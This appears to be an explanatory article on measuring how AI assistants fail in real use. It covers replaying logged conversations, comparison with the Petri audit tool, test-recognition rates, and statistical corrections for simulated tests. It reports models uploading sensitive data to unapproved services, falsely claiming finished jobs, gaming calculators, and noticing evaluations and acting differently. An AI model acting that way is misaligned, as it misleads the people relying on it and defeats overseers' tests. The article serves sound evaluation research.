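Many assistants now act through software tools, so a replay has to supply the results of the new model's tool calls. If the new model repeats a train search from last month on a live system, the timetable may have changed or the ticket may have sold out. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems is also dangerous, because it might leak data or delete files.

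Williams and colleagues used a second language model to imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding assistant. This second model could consult the original session's record, so it could return the original result if the new model repeated a command. It could also run commands on a copy of the code from that time, look up past tool calls and their results, and read but not change network services.

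To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the imitator had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions through GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones, and according to OpenAI the differences were just about within the margin of error.

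A simulation that fools GPT-5.4 might not fool a later model. The more the new model differs from the one in the original session, the more likely it is to take a different route, which makes the record of that session less useful. The researchers could use only sessions for which they had the complete code, so the result may not hold for work that depends on email, payments or other people.

OpenAI has since used replays of employees' coding tasks in its safety report on a new release, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. In about one task in 400, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. Replay can easily detect failures this common, and the quality of the simulated tools matters more for detecting them than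 the number of conversations.

### Replaying public conversations

Researchers outside the company don't have its logs, but they can replay public ones. The best test of this uses WildChat, a set of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recorded between April 2023 and May 2024.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to forecast their failure rates. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would fail less often in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. An outsider could therefore use WildChat to tell a failure that affects one answer in 1,000 from one that affects one in 100,000, but it is a poor way to choose between two similar models.

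In a companion post, Sheahan and Carroll ran the same kind of test for 19 kinds of failure on five models, adding GPT-5 and the older o3. Their figures are not directly comparable with the paper's. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. They also ranked the five models on each failure by WildChat rate and by real rate, and the average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In the replayed WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at close to its real rate, although the models in the original conversations did not do this.

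WildChat was much less accurate for failures connected with tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll put six failures in this group, including calculator hacking and false claims to have finished a job, and report that the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error factor of 3.6 for all eight forms of misalignment. Since no error factor can be below 1, the six could have averaged at most about 4.5, so the two figures presumably use different methods of averaging. A difference in accuracy is still to be expected, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

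Some of the graders read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which outsiders can't do because OpenAI doesn't publish it. Without it, the average error for misalignment rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times in the paper, a difference that could be due to chance, and from 3.6 to 4.0 times in the companion post. In the post, the error roughly tripled for one failure, presenting uncertain information as certain. A grader can often recognise an invented search result from the conversation, but it is much harder to tell from a confident answer alone that the model had doubts.

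The comparison with real traffic covers only OpenAI's models. WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT, and Williams and colleagues don't know whether these conversations would predict the failures of another company's assistant equally well. The tests also included ChatGPT's surrounding safety systems, so an outsider who accesses the model another way may not be testing quite the same product.

### Agreement with synthetic audits

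Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They collected answers to 10,000 prompts from 15 models made by four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any behaviour it considered misaligned. They then compared the results with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which a language model plays the user over many turns and tries to draw out dangerous behaviour, such as deception or resistance to human oversight.

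The two methods ranked the 11 models they had in common almost identically. They put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order, and the rank correlation was 0.973. This is surprising because Petri's conversations are synthetic and deliberately extreme, while WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary requests.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. WildChat may measure a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs how a model acts when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as making things up or giving in to users too easily, in which case neither method provides much evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. They don't know which is right. A developer could test the second explanation by comparing the rankings on Petri's most serious failures alone.

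The models' ages may also explain some of the agreement. Scores on both methods improved over time, and any two tests on which newer models score better will rank models from several generations similarly, even if the tests have nothing else in common. Similar rankings would be more informative for models released at about the same time. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer some of the models' names from their release dates on Petri's chart.

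The grader was an OpenAI model, so it might also have favoured other OpenAI models. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading with o3, only 5 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models changed order. But o3 is an OpenAI model too, so this doesn't rule out a bias the two graders share.

The result suggests that synthetic conversations can rank models much as WildChat does. It doesn't show that either ranking matches real use, because nobody compared them with the other companies' traffic. For OpenAI's models, where that comparison was possible, the order based on WildChat was often wrong for individual failures.

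### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in real use, which makes the test a poor predictor of real behaviour. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways, and the table compares the results for real conversations and traditional tests.

| Sign of awareness | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
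|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning states that someone is evaluating its alignment | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

OpenAI calls the last of these "metagaming" and counts it whether or not the model is in a test. In replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations. The separate copy classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, a slightly smaller share than for real conversations.

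GPT-5.2 could often identify traditional tests by their format, citing exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. Models commonly overestimate the number of tests. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, all nine models in an earlier study did so when they classified 1,000 conversations.

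These figures show that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked to. But the much lower rates in the other two rows suggest that, while working, it often doesn't think about whether it is being tested, or at least doesn't write such thoughts down.

A forum discussion of Williams and colleagues' paper suggests why replay could score even lower than real use. According to one commenter, models become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, in real conversations as well as replayed ones. Replays without simulated tools may contain fewer such surprises. If so, the slightly lower rate would be another sign that replay reproduces real use imperfectly.

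Newer models may be harder to deceive. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which is several generations newer than GPT-5.2. In December 2026, OpenAI conceded that replay has the same problem as traditional tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that inconsistencies in simulated tool results can reveal that a situation is artificial, even if the task came from a real user. The 5.1% figure comes from ordinary chats with an older model, so it can't establish whether current coding agents would recognize a replay as artificial.

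Awareness of being evaluated doesn't always make a model behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI, who tested whether six models would respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real Codex sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57.0–83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6–23.5% of real sessions.

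The results apparently depended on what the model thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings respected them 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text respected the warnings only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they mistook them for a trick. The researchers matched test cases to real sessions only approximately, so differences in the tasks may explain part of the gap.

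The test therefore overstated how often models failed. However, OpenAI reports that models with higher scores in the test also tended to do better in production. A developer could have used the test to choose between two models, but not to estimate how often either would ignore a warning.

To make synthetic messages look more like real ones, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program trained language models on WildChat to turn a short description into a message that a user might have typed. A language model judge found these messages much harder to distinguish from real ones than messages written by an ordinary chat model. The trained models did worse on coding requests, which WildChat mostly lacks.

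The researchers then gave one generator to Petri and ran 50 audits for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. When the judge compared only the first messages of an audit and a real conversation, it picked the synthetic one as real 47% of the time, up from 23% without the generator. When it compared complete conversations, the generator made no difference. The judge could still identify the audits by their harmful situations and unnatural escalation. The researchers concluded that the generator was not worth adding to Petri.

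This experiment was small, and the judge was also suspicious of real conversations about harmful subjects. But it shows why replay has an advantage over imitating users' wording more closely. A recorded opening includes the user's whole situation and how the conversation developed, and a more realistic first message can't supply either.

Anthropic builds some of its tests from real internal conversations. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company nevertheless thinks its models may recognise tests more often than it can detect, and plans to keep relying on other kinds of evidence too.

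### What a recorded opening cannot show

Suppose a caller asks for a train to Cambridge and the new assistant replies, "Do you mean Cambridge or Cambridge North?" The replay ends there, so the grader has to judge the reply without knowing whether the caller would have found it helpful or hung up. A simulated caller could continue the conversation from the real opening, but the later turns would have the faults of simulated users. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, though they describe these experiments as preliminary. They were also counting faults in single answers, which depend less on the user's reaction than the success of a booking does.

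Some failures develop over hours of work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the company's existing pre-release evaluations had not captured, so the company paused the model's internal use. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to do something unwanted. Having a new model answer an old chat message would be unlikely to reveal such behaviour, because users had never given the earlier assistant tasks of that length.

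OpenAI estimates that its method also can't measure failures that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. It continues to look for severe but rare failures with tests designed to provoke them.

No outside group appears to have replicated the forecasts. Anyone can replay WildChat, but only a company with real traffic can check whether the predictions were correct. OpenAI's researchers did all the checking described here, using OpenAI's graders on OpenAI's models. A grader that regularly misses a type of failure will miss it both in the replay and after release, so the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are wrong. Williams and colleagues have encouraged other companies to run the same comparison.

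Replay, like the logs it draws on, can't show which feature of a message caused a failure. To find out, the evaluator would have to alter the recorded message and replay both versions.

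## Correcting a large synthetic test with a small real sample

A company that keeps its users' messages private can still count how many contain a typing error or a change of mind. A perturbation test usually mixes easy and difficult messages in the wrong proportions, and these counts are enough to correct the mix. The company also needs some tests with people, because the counts can't correct for simulated users who make the assistant's job easier than real customers would.

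### Weighting each type of message

Suppose that a company sorts the messages its assistant receives into types, such as clean messages, messages with typing errors and messages with self-corrections. If type k makes up a share w_k of real messages and the assistant fails on a share r_k of them, the deployment failure rate is

R = Σ w_k · r_k, summed over all types k.

A perturbation test can estimate each r_k, and each w_k can be calculated from the company's logs. The company doesn't have to release any text, and if the log is large, it can add enough random noise to the counts to protect individual users without changing the shares much. The table shows an invented example.

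| Type of message | Share of real messages | Failure rate | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70% | 2% | 1.4 points |
| Typing error | 20% | 4% | 0.8 points |
| Self-correction | 10% | 12% | 1.2 points |

The deployment failure rate is 3.4%, but a test with equal numbers of each message type would give 6%. Self-corrections would cause two thirds of the failures in that test, but they cause about a third in deployment, where clean messages cause slightly more.

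Rough counts are good enough. If self-corrections really made up 8% of messages and clean ones 72%, the rate would be 3.2%. Errors in the failure rates can matter more, and weighting doesn't fix them. If synthetic typing errors hurt performance more than human ones, as in NoiseQA, the weighted average will still overstate the failure rate.

### Overlapping and missing types

The formula assumes that every message belongs to exactly one type, but real error types can overlap. Náplava and colleagues point out that a capitalisation error is also a spelling error, so they added their error types on top of one another in a fixed order instead of treating them as separate. Errors also cluster, because a hurried writer makes several at once. KaziText therefore records both the average error rate and how much it varies from sentence to sentence.

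Suppose that 5% of all messages contain both a typing error and a self-correction, 15% contain only a typing error, 5% contain only a self-correction, and the other 75% are clean. If the effects of the two problems add up, the assistant fails on 14% of messages with both, and the overall failure rate is still 3.4%. If the problems make each other worse and the assistant fails on 30% of messages with both, the overall rate is 4.2%. Ten kinds of problem can combine in 1,024 ways, so an evaluator can realistically test only the most common combinations.

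A type that nobody has listed is harder to deal with. If 5% of callers answer a question the assistant didn't ask, the company counts their messages as clean, and the assistant fails on 30% of those messages, the true failure rate is 4.8%, but the formula still gives 3.4%. Grading 400 real conversations might not reveal the difference, because the margin of error would be about two percentage points, but reading the failed ones probably would. With one message per conversation, about 19 of the 400 would fail, and six of them would involve a caller who answered the wrong question.

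### Measuring a simulator's error directly

Simulated users differ from people in too many ways for anyone to list and weight. An evaluator can instead measure the combined effect of these differences by running some tasks with both people and the simulator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a general way to combine a few trusted measurements with many easily obtained predictions that may be wrong. For averages, the method is closely related to one that survey statisticians have long used.

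Let Yᵢ be 1 if the agent succeeds on task i with a person and 0 if it fails, and let fᵢ be the result on the same task with a simulated user. The evaluator runs n tasks with both and N further tasks with the simulator only. The corrected success rate is

θ = (average of f over the N tasks) − (average of f − Y over the n tasks).

The second term estimates how much the simulator inflates the agent's success rate. Suppose the agent succeeds on 78% of 2,000 tasks that the evaluator runs only with the simulator. On 100 further tasks, it succeeds 77% of the time with the simulator and 64% of the time with people. The simulator's results are 13 points too high, so the corrected rate is 78 − 13, or 65%.

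The same calculation can start from the human result. People reached 64%, but the simulator scored one point lower on those 100 tasks than on the other 2,000, which suggests that the 100 were slightly harder than average. Adding the point back gives 65%. A constant bias in the simulator cancels out, so a simulator that always scores 13 points too high is as useful here as one with no bias.

The simulator's value depends on whether it succeeds and fails on the same tasks as people do. The 95% confidence interval is

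θ ± 1.96 · √(σ²_{f−Y} / n + σ²_f / N),

where σ²_{f−Y} is the variance of the difference between the two results on a task, and σ²_f is the variance of the simulator's results. If simulated and human results tend to agree, their difference varies little and the interval is narrow. In the example, the 100 human results alone would have a margin of error of 9.4 points. If the correlation between simulated and human results is 0.7, the correction reduces the margin to 7.2 points.

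If the correlation is only 0.3, the margin grows to 10.6 points, and the evaluator would do better to ignore the simulator. The correction subtracts a simulated result from each human one, so when the two are weakly correlated, it mostly adds the simulator's random variation to the variation in the human results. If both sets of results vary equally, the correction helps only when their correlation is above 0.5.

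### Tuning the correction

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by deciding from the data how much to rely on the predictions. Their estimate multiplies the adjustment by a number λ:

θ_λ = (average of Y over the n tasks) + λ · (average of f over the N tasks − average of f over the n tasks).

With λ = 1 this is the original correction, and with λ = 0 it is the human average alone. The best value is

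λ* = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(f)],

which the evaluator estimates from the paired tasks. In the example, λ* is about 0.8 if the correlation is 0.7, and about 0.3 if it is 0.3. The estimates are then 64.8% and 64.3%.

| Method | Margin if correlation is 0.7 | Margin if correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people only | 9.4 points | 9.4 points |
| Untuned correction | 7.2 points | 10.6 points |
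| Tuned correction | 6.9 points | 9.0 points |

*PPI++* includes simulations with 10,000 predictions, made by adding low, moderate or high random noise to the true values. The tuned method was essentially never worse than the untuned correction or the trusted data alone, and with moderate noise it clearly beat both. At that noise level, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.7 with the true values but varied twice as much, so the untuned correction was no better than the trusted data alone. With high noise, the formulas imply that the untuned interval was about twice as wide as the one from trusted data alone.

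When simulated tasks far outnumber human ones, tuning multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation. The number of people needed for a given margin shrinks by the same factor. At a correlation of 0.7, 100 people therefore give as much precision as about 196 (100 / 0.51), or about 188 if there are only 2,000 simulated tasks. At a correlation of 0.3, they give as much as about 110. For 100 people to give as much precision as 1,000, the correlation would have to be about 0.95.

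Pass-or-fail results limit how high the correlation can be. If the simulator succeeds on 77% of tasks and people on 64%, the two must disagree on at least 13% of them. The correlation then can't exceed about 0.73, and 100 people plus the simulator can't give a more precise estimate than about 213 people alone. Chance lowers the correlation further, because an agent may pass a task in one conversation and fail it in the next. An evaluator can reduce the effect of chance by running each task several times with the simulator and using the share of successes as f. The extra runs cost little, but a developer who can afford 200 people may not need the simulator.

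An evaluator who plans to use the correction should choose a simulator by this correlation, not by how human it sounds or how close its average is to the human average. Calculating the correlation requires paired runs with people and simulators, like those Zhou and colleagues collected. Calibration error doesn't measure it. A simulator that scores 13 points too high in every difficulty group has a calibration error of 13, but its results may still closely match people's on which tasks are harder.

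### Choosing the tasks and the people

The correction assumes that the paired tasks and the simulator-only tasks are random samples from the same pool. A developer might break this assumption by giving people only the short tasks to save on wages. Suppose that half of all tasks are short, with a gap of 5 points between the simulator and people, and half are long, with a gap of 21 points. Pairing only the short ones would lead the developer to subtract 5 points instead of 13 and report a success rate of 73%. The confidence interval would not reflect this error, because it accounts only for chance.

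Random selection also isn't enough if the pool is unlike real use. When paid participants play customers in benchmark tasks, the correction gives a good estimate only of how the agent performs with them on those tasks. Real customers may behave differently, as the public did on Pittsburgh's bus line. A company could get closer to deployment by grading a random sample of real conversations, summarising what each user wanted, and having the simulator pursue the same goals with the same assistant. The real conversations would then supply Y.

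The mix of people in the real sample also matters. The simulator in Seshadri and colleagues' study greatly overestimated results for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and a correction based only on speakers of Standard American English would have left most of that error in place. If the sample includes both groups but in the wrong proportions, the evaluator can weight each person to restore the right ones. Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the sample. ppi_py, a software package for these methods, accepts weights for both the paired and the simulator-only data, and estimates λ automatically.

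### A test on machine translation

The same correction works for model graders, with Y as a person's grade for an answer and f as the model's grade for the same answer. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested it on six machine translation datasets in which people had already scored every translation. They treated the full set of human scores as the truth, then simulated having only 20 to 200 of those scores, along with automatic scores for 800 other source texts. They repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size.

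One study estimated how much better one translation system was than another. When it relied only on GEMBA, a grader that uses a language model, the 95% confidence intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After GEMBA's scores were corrected with a small sample of human scores, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone. MetricX, a modern automatic metric, narrowed the intervals much more than BLEU did.

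Gao and colleagues propose ranking graders by the share of human scores each one saves. They estimate this share as the average squared correlation between human and automatic score differences, following a rule of thumb from *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). Even a grader that consistently prefers the worse translation is useful by this measure, because squaring makes a negative correlation positive and tuning reverses the sign of the adjustment.

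The study also shows that developers choosing between two assistants can compare them more precisely by giving both the same inputs. Using different inputs increased the variance of the corrected comparison for nearly every pair of systems, and the average increase ranged from 11% to 167% across datasets.

The method is less reliable with very few human scores, because the evaluator has to estimate both λ and the margin of error from them. In simulations with a small human sample and occasional extreme scores, the standard significance test too often detected differences that did not exist. Gao and colleagues offer an alternative test that avoids this but misses more real differences. The problem may be milder for pass-or-fail results, which can't include extreme scores, but an evaluator with 20 human results should still be cautious.

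### Sampling rare failures more heavily

A random human sample is inefficient for rare failures, even with tuning and a good grader. The model grader in the earlier example caught all 10 failures in 100,000 conversations but raised about 100 false alarms, so its correlation with the truth is only about 0.3. The correction would therefore save just 9% of the human grading. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would probably contain no failures.

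It is more efficient to oversample risky inputs and weight the results back, as Pinterest does with risky posts. If D(x) is how often input x occurs in use and q(x) is how often the evaluator samples it, the failure rate is approximately

R ≈ (1/n) Σ [D(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · failᵢ,

where failᵢ is 1 if the assistant fails on the i-th sampled input and 0 otherwise.

If 1% of messages are risky, and the assistant fails on 1% of those and one in 100,000 of the rest, its true failure rate is about 11 per 100,000 messages. A random sample of 20,000 messages would contain about two failures. If the evaluator instead samples 10,000 messages from each group, the risky half should contain about 100 failures, which is enough to measure that group's failure rate to within a fifth.

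Rare failures among the ordinary messages still make the estimate unstable. In about nine samples out of ten, none of the 10,000 ordinary messages fails and the estimate is close to 10 per 100,000. In most of the other samples, one ordinary message fails. That failure counts 99 times as much as a failure in the risky group, so the estimate rises to about 20 per 100,000. Oversampling therefore works best when the evaluator can identify nearly all of the risky inputs, and it helps little with failures that nobody expected.

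This correction also requires knowing how likely the evaluator was to select each input, which is unknown for OpenAI's Challenging Prompts. Williams and colleagues instead took each failure's rate on these prompts and its real rate in earlier GPT-5 models, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two rates. They then used the line to predict the real rate for GPT-5.4. Replay was more accurate than this method for six of the nine failures. Each line was fitted to at most three earlier models, so real rates from more releases might improve the predictions considerably.

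### Forecasting failures that the test never showed

A test with no failures still gives some information about how likely failures are, because a model that answers a question safely once may fail if asked it many times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's probability of producing a failure, then use the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest probability in a much larger deployment.

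They found that the logarithm of the highest failure probability shrinks toward zero by a roughly constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of failure and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will fail about 0.2% of the time and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

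In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts of the highest risk among 90,000 queries, based on just 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is accurate enough for a warning but not for a precise failure rate. Each forecast depends on only the ten riskiest queries in the test, so a different sample could give a noticeably different result. The method also assumes that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so it can't correct an unrepresentative sample.

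Estimating such small probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly takes a very large number of answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that number by oversampling risky answers instead of risky questions. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weight each failure by p/q, where p is the original model's probability of writing that answer and q is the altered version's. This gave similar results to ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. A failure probability of about one in 10,000 could be estimated from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including a single failure. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial assistants.

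These estimates also showed how much a request's wording matters. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request, the most effective rewording raised the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A test that uses only one wording of each request can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the risk from users who phrase the same request differently.

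The researchers then used 30% of the reworded requests to reliably predict the highest risk among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both parts, which would make prediction easier than it is for new requests. Their queries were also either harmful by design or likely to provoke flattery or invented facts. The researchers suggest modeling ordinary users' prompts and estimating how often failures occur on those, which would bring the method closer to measuring a deployment failure rate.
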